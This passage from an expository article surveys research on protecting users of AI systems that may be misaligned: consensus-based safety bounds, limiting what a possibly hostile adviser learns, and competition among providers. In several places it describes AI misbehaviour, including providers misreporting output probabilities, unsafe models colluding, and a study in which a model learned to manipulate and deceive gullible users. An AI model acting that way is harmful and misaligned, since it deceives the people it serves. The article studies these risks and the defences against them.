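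The example also shows why one safe model isn't enough. If the user assumes only one and sets $s=1$, the algorithm uses the lowest number in each row, which is 0 for both sound programs and 0.01 for the flawed one. Each attempt then returns the flawed program 1 per cent of the time and nothing otherwise, so the risk bound still holds, but every answer she gets is flawed. To guarantee that the algorithm usually answers, Kalai and colleagues require a majority of safe models that often give similar probabilities to the same answers. They measure this overlap by adding up, over all answers, the lowest probability that any safe model gives. With two safe models out of three and an overlap of 0.2, the chance of abstaining is at most $0.9^n$. Reducing this bound to 10 per cent takes 22 attempts, which also raises the risk bound to 22 times the safe models' risk.

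Overlap is easy for a yes-or-no question but much harder for a long answer. Two safe models may write the same program in different words, and small differences in style multiply over a long text. Kalai and colleagues cite experiments in which even models trained by the same method had little overlap. They suggest designing systems for overlap, for instance by letting large models give short hints to a small trusted model that writes the final answer.

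One test of the method used images, and one of the three sources hid a made-up card number in its pictures. Over 30 prompts, the algorithm never returned a picture containing the number, and it never abstained when allowed four attempts. The test was easy because the two ordinary sources were the same image model, so they overlapped completely, and the third gave its own picture a probability of 1, which made it stand out.

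*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) criticises the method for abstaining too often and for weakening when unsafe models collude to give safe answers low probabilities. It proposes a version that never abstains. After a set number of failures, this version returns one of the rejected answers, chosen by a second ranking of the models' probabilities. But Kalai and colleagues prove a limit on any method that always answers. Let $Z$ be the chance that a single attempt of their algorithm succeeds. For some answer and some choice of which $s$ models are safe, a method that always answers must return that answer at least $1/Z$ times as often as the safe models do on average. In the program example this factor is about 2.5, but it grows without limit as the overlap disappears, so abstaining is part of what protects the user.

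She also needs accurate output probabilities, which a company may withhold or misreport. Suppose the malicious provider always writes the flawed program but reports its probability as zero. The two lowest reported probabilities for that program are then 0 and 0.01, and the algorithm accepts it three times out of four. Each attempt returns the flawed program about 25 per cent of the time instead of 1 per cent. The guarantee is therefore most useful to someone who can run the models herself.

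If none of the models is safe, the bound still holds but doesn't guarantee safety, since it only compares the algorithm with the safest models available. The algorithm also can't produce good advice from biased models. If two drug makers' models each recommend only their own maker's drug, the algorithm always abstains when $s=1$ and picks one of the two recommendations at random when $s=2$. Competition between the same two companies, however, could lead both to tell the truth.

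### One provider of unknown alignment

A user with only one provider can still limit its potential harm by controlling what information she gives it. In *Friend or Foe*, Fudenberg and Liang (2025) ask how much she should share with an AI system that may be either perfectly aligned or completely hostile.

In their model, a doctor gains 1 for treating a patient who needs treatment, loses 1 for treating one who doesn't, and gets 0 for leaving a patient untreated. Suppose she knows that 30 per cent of her patients need treatment but not which ones. She can give the AI system another attribute of each patient, such as the timing of an irregular heartbeat, and ask how it relates to the need for treatment. The system knows the true relationship and may lie about it, but she would notice if its report were inconsistent with the 30 per cent.

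If the attribute marks out a share $r$ of the patients, up to 30 per cent, the system can persuade her to treat only those patients. To make her treat the rest as well, it would have to claim that at least half of them need treatment, which would be more than 30 per cent of all patients. In the best case everyone she treats needs it and she gains $r$. In the worst case none of them does and she loses $r$. If she puts a weight of $\alpha$ on the worst case, a larger $r$ is worth

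$$(1-\alpha)\,r-\alpha\,r=(1-2\alpha)\,r .$$

She should therefore give the system as much information as it can use if $\alpha$ is below 1/2, and none if $\alpha$ is above 1/2. A doctor who refuses to mistreat more than 10 per cent of her patients can choose an attribute that applies to only that many of them.

The trade-off is worse when she is less certain what to do without advice. Suppose 40 per cent of patients need treatment, and the attribute identifies exactly those patients. A hostile system can report that nobody in this group needs treatment and that two thirds of the others do. This also fits what she knows, since two thirds of 60 per cent is 40 per cent. She then treats the 60 per cent who don't need treatment.

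| Attribute given to the AI system | Best case | Worst case | Best choice when |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | $\alpha>1/2$ |
| Marks out just under 20% of patients | +0.2 | −0.2 | $1/3<\alpha<1/2$ |
| Marks out 40% of patients | +0.4 | −0.6 | $\alpha<1/3$ |

Marking out fewer than 20 per cent of patients works as a hedge because it leaves more than 80 per cent unmarked. The system can't report that half of the unmarked patients need treatment, because that would be more than 40 per cent of all patients, and only 40 per cent need it.

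The cut-off at 1/2 depends on the doctor knowing nothing about how the attribute relates to the need for treatment. Fudenberg and Liang also let the doctor choose evidence that could prove a patient needs treatment but could never rule it out. Even patients whom a hostile system picks for treatment then have some chance of needing it. If 30 per cent of patients need treatment, she should share some information as long as $\alpha$ is below about 0.71, even if the system is more likely to be hostile than not.

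The best and worst cases are both extreme. The best case assumes that the system is honest and that the attribute is highly informative. The worst case assumes a hostile system, which is worse than a commercially biased one because the biased system would still recommend its sponsor's drug to patients who need it. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) considers more moderate differences in values. It concludes that letting an AI system make every decision requires near-perfect alignment, but that letting a moderately misaligned system make a particular type of decision can be rational if its information is sufficiently better than the user's.

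In shopping, for example, extra information can hurt a user. *Et Tu, Brute?* (2026) considers a personal AI agent that infers its user's wealth from the data she shares and recommends more expensive products to richer users, even if she has asked it not to. The definition requires only that the agent's recommendations vary with wealth in this way, not that the agent have intentions. A user who withheld the data that reveal her wealth would be reasoning like the cautious doctor.

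### Using disagreement to find the honest adviser

A second AI system could help the doctor if she knows that one of the two is honest. In the example with 40 per cent in need, the honest system would report that everyone in the marked group needs treatment, and the hostile one would report that nobody does. Each report fits what she already knows, but she could tell which is false by checking a single past patient from that group whose outcome is known. A hostile system that expected such a check might tell a less extreme lie, which would take more cases to expose.

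*Refereed Learning* (Canetti, Linder and Wagaman, 2025) shows how much this kind of disagreement can reduce the need for checking. A learner must choose the better of two opaque models with help from two competing advisers, only one of whom is honest. The learner needs to check the true answer for only one case to choose a model whose error is at most, say, 1 per cent greater than the better model's. More precision requires longer messages from the advisers but no more checking. With a single adviser, the learner would have to check almost every possible case to do comparably well.

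The learner doesn't need to know which adviser is honest, but does need a trustworthy source for that one answer and needs to know that one of the advisers is honest. If both were dishonest, they could tell the same lie, leaving no disagreement to investigate.

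## What changes when the providers also serve other users

The guarantees so far concern a single user, and each provider cares only about what she does. Real providers serve many people, and a company that would tell one doctor the truth may withhold it because its model would tell a second doctor the same thing. Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition*, extend the selection game to many users who want different things. They find that competition can still serve all of them, but how strict a condition the providers' aims must meet depends on whether providers can treat users differently.

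There are now $n$ users. User $i$ has a utility $u_i(a_i,y)$, which depends on her own action $a_i$ and the state $y$. Provider $j$ has a utility $U_j(a_1,\dots,a_n,y)$, which depends on every user's action and the state. Each user still picks a single provider.

In the personalised game, a provider commits to a separate rule for each user, and each user sees only the rules that apply to her. This models chatbots with accounts, memory and user profiles. In the anonymous game, each provider commits to one public rule for everyone, as when a company releases a model that anyone can download. The model's responses can still depend on what a user types, but not on who she is.

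### Weak and strong market alignment

Weak market alignment requires each provider's utility to split into a separate part for each user, and each user's utility to be a weighted sum of the parts that concern her. Formally, for every provider $j$ in some set $T$ and for every user $i$,

$$\Big|\,U_j-\Big(\sum_{i}\lambda_{ji}F_{ji}(a_i,y)+c_j\Big)\Big|\le\varepsilon_P ,\qquad
\Big|\,u_i-\Big(\sum_{j\in T}w_{ji}F_{ji}(a_i,y)+c_i\Big)\Big|\le\varepsilon_U .$$

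Here $F_{ji}$ describes what provider $j$ wants user $i$ to do, and $\lambda_{ji}$ is how much it cares about her compared with its other users. The weights $w_{ji}$ play the same role as in the convex hull condition and cannot be negative. Only providers that care about a user can count towards her sum, and every user needs at least one such provider. With a single user, this reduces to the convex hull condition.

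The two drug makers from the earlier example satisfy weak market alignment if each company's total gain is the sum of its gains from individual doctors, because their biases cancel for each doctor separately. A company that profits only when two doctors prescribe the same drug doesn't satisfy it, because what the company gains from one doctor's choice depends on the other's.

Strong market alignment requires each provider's utility to be a weighted sum of the users' own utilities:

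$$\Big|\,U_j-\Big(\sum_{i}\lambda_{ji}\,u_i(a_i,y)+c_j\Big)\Big|\le\varepsilon\quad\text{for every } j\in T ,$$

again with no negative weights, and with at least one provider in $T$ that cares about each user. Such a provider may favour some users over others, but it has no other aims. This is Harsanyi's theorem in its original roles, with the provider as society and the users as its members. The condition holds exactly if the provider accepts every change that makes no user worse off.

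The strong condition implies the weak one. If $F_{ji}=u_i$, the provider's utility splits as required, with $\varepsilon_P=\varepsilon$. The user's utility is then an average of copies of itself, so $\varepsilon_U=0$.

The converse fails, as the evenly biased drug makers show. When drug A is the right one, the maker of A gets 1 if all the doctors prescribe correctly and 0 if none do. When drug B is the right one, it gets 1/2 either way. No weights on the doctors' utilities fit both cases, and the smallest possible error is 1/4. Collina and colleagues give an example in which the weak condition holds exactly and the strong condition's error is at least 1/2. The strong condition therefore lacks much of the convex hull condition's appeal, since a provider that favours its own product generally violates the strong condition even if a rival's bias cancels out its own.

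Only the providers in $T$ need to qualify. A provider outside $T$ can't invalidate the result, because a user chooses it only if it serves her at least as well as the others. This matters most for the strong condition, which would otherwise fail as soon as one company with its own agenda entered the market.

### What the qualifying providers all know

In the one-user model, all the providers had the same information, but now each may have its own. The proof for the personalised game needs every qualifying provider to be able to offer the user the same rule. Collina and colleagues therefore compare her outcome with what she would get from an aligned provider that had only the information common to all the providers in $T$. Below, $V_i$ denotes this benchmark.

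Common information can include more than the data the companies both hold. Suppose company 1 has a test that identifies the right drug out of two 90 per cent of the time, and company 2 has a test that is 80 per cent accurate. Company 1 can imitate the weaker test by reversing its own result one time in eight, so both can offer 80 per cent accuracy. If the two drugs are equally likely to be right and the doctor has no other evidence, $V_i$ is 0.8, even though company 1 could help her more. Leaving company 2 out of $T$ raises the benchmark to 0.9, but company 1 must then satisfy the alignment condition alone.

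The formal definition needs a small correction. It requires the imitation to have the right statistical relationship with the state, but if the user has her own evidence, the imitation must have the right relationship with that too. Suppose she sees one coin toss and wants to know whether it matches a second, which only provider 1 sees. Provider 2 sees an unrelated third toss. Neither provider's toss alone gives any information about the answer, so the definition treats the two tosses as interchangeable, but only provider 1's helps her.

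### A separate rule for each user

In every equilibrium of the personalised game, weak market alignment guarantees user $i$ an expected utility of at least

$$V_i-2\varepsilon_U-2\varepsilon_P\,\mu_i ,\qquad \mu_i=\sum_{j\in T:\;w_{ji}>0}\frac{w_{ji}}{\lambda_{ji}} .$$

The proof applies the one-user argument to each user in turn. If a provider in $T$ switched to the benchmark rule for one user, the other users wouldn't see the change, so they would act as before, and their terms in the provider's utility would cancel. This leaves the inequality from the one-user proof, with the provider's interest in that one user multiplied by $\lambda_{ji}$. Dividing by $\lambda_{ji}$ produces the term $\mu_i$.

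That term can be very large. Suppose the two evenly biased drug makers each serve 1,000 doctors and care about them equally. Then $\lambda_{ji}$ is 1/1,000 and $w_{ji}$ is 1, so $\mu_i$ is 2,000. To keep the doctor's loss from this source below 0.1, $\varepsilon_P$ must be below 0.000025. The bound is this small because $\varepsilon_P$ is on the scale of the provider's whole business, of which one doctor is a tiny part.

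The bound is probably too pessimistic, since the argument still works if the unexplained part of a provider's utility barely changes when one user changes her action. Collina and colleagues also suggest that the weights could apply to groups, such as types of consumer or voter. A group matters more to a provider than one person does, but its members must want much the same thing.

### One rule for everyone

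With a single public rule, weak market alignment is no longer enough. Collina and colleagues construct an example in which two providers stay silent in equilibrium even though both know exactly what the users need.

Put in medical terms, two doctors have patients with the same disease, and exactly one of 11 drugs will work, each with equal probability. Both companies know which. Each doctor can prescribe a drug or refer her patient to a clinic. The right drug is worth 1 to her, a referral 0.1 and a wrong drug nothing. Company 1 gets 1/3 if doctor 1 prescribes the right drug and 2/3 if doctor 2 makes a referral, perhaps because it owns the clinic near doctor 2. Company 2's interests are the reverse:

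$$U_1=\tfrac13\,\mathbb 1[a_1\text{ right}]+\tfrac23\,\mathbb 1[a_2\text{ referral}],\qquad
U_2=\tfrac23\,\mathbb 1[a_1\text{ referral}]+\tfrac13\,\mathbb 1[a_2\text{ right}] .$$

Weak market alignment holds exactly. Doctor 1's utility is the part company 1 cares about plus 0.1 times the part company 2 cares about. Doctor 2's utility is the same with the companies swapped.

| What the doctors learn | What they do | Each doctor gets | Each company gets |
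|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Refer | 0.1 | 2/3 |
| The right drug | Prescribe it | 1 | 1/3 |

If both companies stay silent, a doctor who guesses is right one time in 11, so a guess is worth about 0.09 and both doctors refer. Company 1 would like to inform doctor 1, but doctor 2 also sees anything it publishes and responds the same way. However likely the doctors are to prescribe instead of referring, company 1 loses at least twice as much from doctor 2 as it gains from doctor 1. Company 2 faces the same problem, so silence from both is an equilibrium. With a longer list of drugs and a less valuable referral, the doctors' share of the benchmark can be arbitrarily small.

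Full disclosure by both companies is also an equilibrium, as it was for the two prosecutors. A market with public rules may therefore serve the doctors well, but it isn't guaranteed to.

Personalisation removes the bad equilibrium. When both companies are silent, each gets a payoff of 2/3. Company 1 can raise its payoff to 1 by informing doctor 1 alone, and company 2 can do the same with doctor 2. If both do this, both doctors learn the right drug and each company gets 1/3.

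An anonymous model can't achieve this by asking the doctor who she is, because doctor 2 would claim to be doctor 1. Personalisation works only if the companies can recognise their users and the doctors don't share the answers they receive. If doctor 1 shared hers, company 1 would again have a reason to say nothing.

### What strong alignment adds

Silence in this example benefits both companies and hurts both doctors, which is impossible if each company's utility is a weighted sum of the doctors' utilities. Collina and colleagues show that strong market alignment restores the guarantee in the anonymous game, provided that each provider in $T$ has one rule that is best for all of its users at once. Full disclosure is always such a rule if messages are long enough. User $i$ then gets at least

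$$V_i-\frac{2\varepsilon}{\lambda_i^*},\qquad \lambda_i^*=\max_{j\in T}\lambda_{ji} ,$$

in every equilibrium. If she were getting less, the provider that cares most about her could switch to its best rule and win her. Nobody else would lose, since the provider's existing users would have a better rule and everyone else could stay where they were. The provider would therefore gain as well. This argument relies on one provider's incentive and doesn't need several biases to cancel.

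The guarantee is weak for users whom no provider cares about much. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.01, a user with $\lambda_i^*=0.2$ loses at most 0.1, but for a user with $\lambda_i^*=0.001$ the bound is 20, which is too large to guarantee anything.

Sometimes no single rule is best for everyone, for instance when messages are short and users need answers to different questions. A provider can then use the first round to ask the user who she is and use the remaining $R-1$ rounds for the rule that suits her best. She has no reason to lie, because the rule for her is already the best one on offer. The cost is one round of conversation. Collina and colleagues show that in every equilibrium she gets at least the benchmark for $R-1$ rounds, minus

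$$\delta_i=\min_{j:\,\lambda_{ji}>0}\left(\Delta_j\,\frac{\sum_{i'\ne i}\lambda_{ji'}}{\lambda_{ji}}+\frac{2\varepsilon}{\lambda_{ji}}\right).$$

Here $\Delta_j$ is the most that any user could lose by moving from provider $j$'s best $R$-round rule to her best shared rule with one round fewer. Because other users could lose this much, a provider might not switch for one person's sake. If $\Delta_j$ is 0.02 and she accounts for a fifth of the provider's concern, the others count four times as much as she does, and the first term is 0.08. If she accounts for a thousandth, the term is almost 20.

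Collina and colleagues expect $\Delta_j$ to be small in long conversations, where one more round adds little. But $\Delta_j$ also includes the value of anything provider $j$ knows that the other qualifying providers don't, and a longer conversation doesn't reduce that value.

### A new user arrives

Suppose a new user enters the market, and providers may want anything from her. In the personalised game, the original users keep the same guarantees, but the new user gets none. A provider may now care less about each original user, but the error in its utility shrinks in the same proportion, so the ratio of error to interest doesn't change.

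In the anonymous game, she can ruin things for everyone. Collina and colleagues show this with a single provider that knows which of two equally likely states is the true one. The original user gets 1 for matching her action to the state and 2/3 for a safe option. The provider gets half of whatever she gets, so it tells her the truth. Then a second user arrives with the same utility as the first, and the provider wants her to take the safe option. Its utility is now

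$$\tfrac14\,\mathbb 1[a_1=y]+\tfrac16\,\mathbb 1[a_1\text{ safe}]+\tfrac12\,\mathbb 1[a_2\text{ safe}] .$$

If the provider tells both users the truth, it gets 1/4. If it says nothing, both users take the safe option, since a guess is worth only 1/2 to them, and the provider gets $\tfrac16+\tfrac12=\tfrac23$. The original user's utility drops from 1 to 2/3 because the provider also serves the other user. A second provider with the same aims wouldn't necessarily help, because silence from both would still be an equilibrium.

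### Whether personalisation protects users or exposes them

These results favour personalisation, but a provider that can tell each user something different can also pick out the users it would profit from misleading. Economists have studied this power for a single sender. For example, *Private Bayesian persuasion* (Arieli and Babichenko, 2019) works out how someone promoting a product should choose a private signal for each potential adopter. Collina and colleagues accept that a single sender can use private signals to exploit each receiver, but argue that competition prevents this because a provider that withholds information from a user can lose her to a rival that offers more.

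The example of the two doctors shows when this reply works. Suppose company 1 is the only provider. In half of the cases below, suppose also that the payoffs are swapped, so each company gets 2/3 when its favoured doctor prescribes the right drug and 1/3 when the other doctor makes a referral.

| Providers | What pays the companies more | Doctors 1 and 2 get, with one rule | Doctors 1 and 2 get, with separate rules |
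|---|---|---|---|
| Company 1 alone | Referrals | 0.1 and 0.1 | 1 and 0.1 |
| Both companies | Referrals | as low as 0.1 and 0.1 | 1 and 1 |
| Company 1 alone | The right drug | 1 and 1 | 1 and 0.1 |
| Both companies | The right drug | 1 and 1 | 1 and 1 |

The objection is correct when company 1 is alone and the right drug pays more. With one rule for both doctors, company 1 has to inform doctor 2 in order to inform doctor 1, but separate rules let it withhold information from doctor 2. Company 2 protects doctor 2 only because it gains when she prescribes the right drug. A second company that also wanted her to refer would help her no more than a second prosecutor helped the judge.

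Collina and colleagues compare their result with a well-known one about prices. Thisse and Vives (1988), in *On the Strategic Choice of Spatial Price Policy*, found that two competing firms each choose to charge customers different prices, even though both might earn more with uniform prices. In the standard example, customers are spread evenly along a line between two firms. Rhodes and Zhou (2024), in *Personalized Pricing and Competition*, explain that everyone pays 1 under uniform pricing, but under personalised pricing a customer a quarter of the way along pays only 1/2, because the more distant firm tries to poach her.

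Rhodes and Zhou also show that this result can reverse when many people would rather buy nothing than pay the uniform price. Personalised prices can then raise profits and hurt consumers. One reason is that some customers want only one firm's product, so they are in much the same position as doctor 2 when company 1 is alone. Consumers can also do worse when only some firms have the data to personalise prices than when all or none do.

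Unequal access to data needn't be harmful in the doctors' case. If only company 1 can recognise the doctors, it informs doctor 1. Company 2 then has no referral from doctor 1 to lose, so it gains by publishing the answer, and doctor 2 learns it too. More generally, the proof for the personalised game still holds if the providers that can recognise users satisfy weak market alignment by themselves.

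A more serious problem is that users may misjudge what a provider is offering them. *Naïveté-Based Discrimination* (Heidhues and Kőszegi, 2017) describes banks whose naive customers overdraw by $2 more than they expect to. Suppose a quarter of customers are naive and the banks compete perfectly. If the banks can't tell who is naive, the example implies an overdraft fee of 50 cents per dollar for everyone. If they can, naive customers pay $2 per dollar and the rest pay no fee. The account's net value then falls from about $4.13 to $3 for naive customers, and from about $5.13 to $5 for the others, because naive customers no longer subsidise them. A rival can't attract naive customers with a lower overdraft fee, since they don't expect to pay much of it.

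The same weakness would undermine the guarantee for AI users. A provider with a better rule wins a user only if she can tell the rule is better, and personalisation lets rivals concentrate on users who can't.

AI models can learn to find such users without anyone intending it. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained a small language model to earn approval from simulated users. In conversations resembling therapy, it learned to encourage harmful behaviour in gullible users and to treat the others appropriately, even when only 2 per cent were gullible. All the users had the same model, so it would count as anonymous in the theory, but it used cues from their backgrounds to tell them apart. Because the users were simulated, the experiment shows that training can produce this behaviour, but not how common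 it is. If a real product worked this way, a gullible user would learn little from the good reviews of the other 98 per cent. She would have to test how the model treats people like her, whereas one test is enough for a rule that treats everyone alike.

A personalised model might also change what the user wants. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) argues for personalisation but warns that a system could gradually shift people's preferences in commercially valuable directions. The theorems treat each user's utility as fixed. If a provider changed it, the user could reach her full benchmark as judged by her new preferences and still be worse off by her old ones.

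Evidence on how much influence personalisation adds is mixed. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 992 people to discuss relationships with a chatbot on five consecutive days. Some chatbots remembered earlier conversations, some had a profile based on a survey, and some had no personal information. People's sense of closeness to the chatbot and their view of its competence changed mainly because of repeated use, whether or not it was personalised, but personalisation did affect how they sought advice and shared information. Akbulut and colleagues also cite earlier persuasion experiments. Tailoring political arguments to the individual had only a small effect in these experiments, but matching messages to people's psychological profiles made them noticeably more persuasive. The chatbots in the 2026 trial had nothing to sell, so its results are weak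 evidence of how far a company could steer its users with personal information.

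## Does a real user's utility meet the condition?

The convex hull guarantees are useful only if real markets come close to meeting the condition, and supporters and sceptics disagree about whether they do. Collina and colleagues argue that a market can meet it much more easily than any single developer can produce an aligned model, and have some data to support this. Other researchers have found that models from different companies often make the same mistakes. If the companies' aims are as alike as their models' mistakes, no weighted average of their utilities will match the user's.

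### Random errors

If every developer aims for the user's utility and misses at random, a large enough market will match it. Collina and colleagues calculate how large. They suppose that, for every action and state, each provider's utility $U_i(a,y)$ is an independent random draw with $u(a,y)$ as its expected value. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages, the plain average of $k$ providers misses $u(a,y)$ by more than $\varepsilon$ with probability at most $2e^{-2k\varepsilon^2}$. The probability of a miss on at least one of the $|\mathcal A||\mathcal Y|$ combinations is no more than the sum of these probabilities, which is below $\delta$ if

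$$k>\frac{\ln(2|\mathcal A||\mathcal Y|)-\ln\delta}{2\varepsilon^2}.$$

With 10 actions, 100 states and a failure probability of 0.05, the numerator is about 10.6. An alignment error of 0.1 then requires about 530 providers, and an error of 0.05 requires about 2,100. Since the user can lose up to $2\varepsilon$, 530 providers still leave a possible loss of 0.2. The guarantee becomes empty when $\varepsilon$ reaches 1/2, and with fewer than 22 providers the formula gives an $\varepsilon$ above that. Collina and colleagues list six companies as examples of providers, and for six the formula gives an $\varepsilon$ of 0.94.

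The number of combinations of action and state matters much less than the size of the error. Multiplying that number by a thousand would raise the figure from 530 to only about 875.

These numbers are sufficient for a plain average, but a real market might need far fewer providers. The formula allows for the largest errors possible on the scale from 0 to 1. If every provider's utility stayed within 0.25 of the user's, a quarter as many providers would be enough. Unequal weights could reduce the number further. Still, the gap between six and 530 is so large that the random-error argument can't show by itself that today's market meets the condition.

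The assumption of independence is also doing most of the work. Averaging removes independent noise, but not a bias that all the providers share.

Even a slight correlation limits what numbers can achieve. If the errors of any two providers have correlation $\rho$, averaging $k$ of them reduces the random error only as much as averaging

$$k_{\text{eff}}=\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. This can never exceed $1/\rho$, so a correlation of just 0.01 makes an unlimited number of providers worth no more than 100 independent ones.

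*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) measures how severe this can be among copies of a single model.

Ten agents running the same model answered 50 questions. Their errors had an average pairwise correlation of 0.68, so by this formula the ten agents were equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters. A prediction market among the ten was right 67.6 per cent of the time, slightly less often than one agent alone. But when the experimenters told some agents to bet against the truth, those agents' errors were negatively correlated with the honest agents' errors. Two companies could likewise build on the same model and still have opposed aims.

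### Fits to ratings and survey answers

Collina and colleagues also tested the condition on data. In one test, they prompted GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model, to score 1,000 moral scenarios from the ETHICS dataset as an ordinary person with common sense would. These scores served as the user's utility. A larger model then rephrased the prompt in 100 ways, and GPT-4.1 mini's scores under each version served as a simulated provider. A second test used MovieLens, a collection of film ratings. The user's utility was the average rating that real viewers gave each film, and the providers were 100 variants of a prompt to rate films as an average viewer would.

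In both tests, Collina and colleagues chose the weights on one part of the data and measured the error on the rest. The table gives the reduction in mean squared error compared with the best single persona.

| Data | Weights that sum to 1 | Any non-negative weights | Personas used, with any non-negative weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | 52% | 52% | about 18 of 100 |
| MovieLens | 71% | 75% | about 26 of 100 |

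The theorems depend on the gap, not its square, so the improvement is smaller than it looks. A 75 per cent reduction in squared error halves the typical gap, and a 52 per cent reduction cuts it by about 31 per cent.

The plain average did badly, and the best single film persona beat it. This counts against the random-error account, because if the errors were random, an average of 100 personas should beat almost any one of them. The film personas probably shared an overall bias, which the weighted fits could correct because a minority leaned the other way. Collina and colleagues found a similar pattern when they started from six moral outlooks, such as those of a utilitarian and a legal analyst, and from fans of six film genres.

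The ETHICS result is weak evidence about real markets because GPT-4.1 mini simulated both the user and all 100 providers. Any bias in the model was present on both sides, so it couldn't appear as alignment error. MovieLens has a real target, the average taste of many viewers, but that is probably easier to match than one viewer's taste. In both tests, the providers were simulated by prompting a model, whereas real providers train different models and have their own interests in what users do.

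A third test used OpinionQA, a 2023 dataset that combines Americans' answers to Pew Research surveys with the answers of nine separate language models. A person's utility was 1 for the answer she chose and 0 for the others, and a model's utility was the probability it gave to each answer. For samples of 50 people from each survey panel, the best non-negative combination of models consistently came closer to people's utilities than the best single model did, and the error generally fell as Collina and colleagues added models. The nine models date from 2023 or earlier, so the result is weak evidence about models on sale now.

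### Average error and worst-case error

The errors reported for these fits are all averages, while the theorems use the largest gap. This difference matters a great deal for survey answers. Suppose a person chose one answer to a question and all nine models gave a higher probability to another. If she switched to that answer, her utility would fall by 1 and every model's utility would rise. By the unanimity test, $\varepsilon$ is then at least 1/2, however good the fit is on every other question. This could easily happen on some question for anyone with a few unusual opinions.

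This may exaggerate the danger, since the proofs require the match to hold only on average over outcomes that can arise. A made-up example shows how far the measures can differ. A doctor faces 100 equally likely cases, each with a right option (worth 1) and a wrong one (worth 0). Every provider's utility equals hers in 95 cases and is reversed in the other five.

| Measure | Value | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
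| Root mean squared error | 0.22 | none follows |
| Largest gap, $\varepsilon$ | 0.50 | $V^*-1$, which is empty |
| Most she can lose through a change no provider opposes, given how often each case occurs | 0.10 | $V^*-0.10$ |

The last figure is 0.10 rather than 0.05 because the providers' gain from five wrong decisions offsets their losses from five more. A moderate average error can therefore come with a useless guarantee or a good one, depending on which measure the user relies on. The published fits don't show which of these is true of a real market.

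### Which groups fit worst

In their work on personalisation, Collina and colleagues return to OpinionQA with demographic groups as the users. A group's utility for an answer is the share of its members who chose it. They use a 2017 survey on gender and health and a 2021 survey on the economy and democracy. Weighted combinations of models again beat the best single model, and each added model helped less than the one before.

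Some groups were consistently harder to match. People who described themselves as very conservative had the largest error of any political ideology in both surveys. Protestants had the largest error among religious groups in 2017, and agnostics did in 2021. Among income groups in 2021, people earning \$100,000 or more had the largest error. The hardest groups had errors 5 to 20 per cent above the average for their category. For race and sex in the 2021 survey, a plain average of the models did almost as well as the best weights, but for religion and political party the choice of weights mattered more.

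These differences look modest partly because groups are easier to match than individuals. A group that splits 60 to 40 on a question resembles a model that hedges, even though each person in the group picked one answer. Someone whose views are unusual even among very conservative people could be much further from every combination of models than the group's error suggests.

The fits also leave out the error that arises when providers' utilities don't split exactly into a separate part for each user. Weak market alignment requires an exact split, and Collina and colleagues define the utilities so that it holds. It may not hold in a real market, and when providers have many users, even a very small error of this kind can make the guarantee fail.

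Strong market alignment, the condition for a single public model, fits worse. Its error is roughly 30 to 40 per cent larger, though the comparison is loose because the two fits have different targets. The bigger problem is that the guarantee multiplies the error by $2/\lambda_i^*$, where $\lambda_i^*$ is the weight a user gets from the provider that cares most about her. For the worst-served ideological group, $1/\lambda_i^*$ was about 7 with the best single model and more than 10,000 with the worst. Even at 7, an error of 0.05 allows a loss of 0.7.

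Adding one or two models reduced this factor by orders of magnitude, because different models matched different groups. For religious groups, the factor leveled off only after four or five models, and the Mormon and Jewish groups relied heavily on particular ones. If one of those models left the market, these groups could lose most of their protection while other users noticed little change.

### Mistakes that models share

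Sceptics can point to much larger comparisons of models. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) examined more than 350 models and measured how often two of them gave the same wrong answer when both were wrong. On one public leaderboard of multiple-choice questions, this happened 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent if the models had picked wrong answers at random. On another, the figures were 42 and 13 per cent. Errors were more alike between models from the same company, and also between more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures.

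*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found the same trend with a measure that adjusts for accuracy and uses the probabilities models assign to each answer. The researchers compared each of 130 models only with models of similar accuracy from other developers, and the overlap in mistakes rose with capability. Harder questions explained little of the increase. The trend was stronger among models trained to follow instructions.

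These are mistakes about facts, while the convex hull condition concerns aims. If every model wrongly believes that drug A works, a perfectly aligned provider with the same belief would mislead the doctor too. The shared mistake lowers the benchmark $V^*$ but does not change $\varepsilon$. The doctor could therefore get bad advice even in a market that meets the condition exactly, because the theorems guarantee her only what an aligned provider with the same knowledge would deliver.

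One comparison by Kim and colleagues comes closer to utilities. They had 20 models from five companies rate how well 60 résumés fitted 30 job descriptions, and rated 450 of the pairs themselves. Each rating expresses how good an action is, in this case interviewing that applicant for that job. For two models of average accuracy from different companies, the differences from the human ratings had a correlation of about 0.65. The correlation was only 0.02 higher for models from the same company, which wasn't a statistically significant increase. By the earlier formula, a correlation of 0.65 means that even a large number of providers is worth only about 1.5 independent ones.

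Part of that correlation comes from the human ratings, because both models' departures are measured from the same rating. If the rater was careless with one résumé, both models appear to err in the same direction. But if the rater was the user and the rating reflected her real preference, both models did miss it, and the correlation is a reason to doubt that her utility meets the condition.

Forecasting errors have the same complication. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions about events, though the models may have seen some of the outcomes in training. An unforeseeable outcome makes every forecast wrong in the same direction, so even honest and independent forecasters would have substantially correlated errors.

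Other recent results are less uniform. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) gave models a deviation score on each of 62 tasks. Eight models had very similar patterns of scores, with a mean correlation of 0.90, but the correlation between Claude and Gemini was only 0.12. The same two companies' models can look independent on some tasks and closely related on others, so a test on one task is weak evidence about another.

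The choice of baseline also matters. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, 2026) shows that excess agreement between models can virtually disappear when the analyst changes the definition of independence or the set of models and questions. Suppose two models answer every easy question correctly and get each hard question right half the time, independently of each other. If half the questions are easy, each model is right 75 per cent of the time. A baseline that ignores difficulty predicts that they will both be right or both be wrong on 62.5 per cent of questions, but they actually do so on 75 per cent. The extra agreement comes from the differences in difficulty between questions, not from a flaw the models share.

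### Similar answers and similar aims

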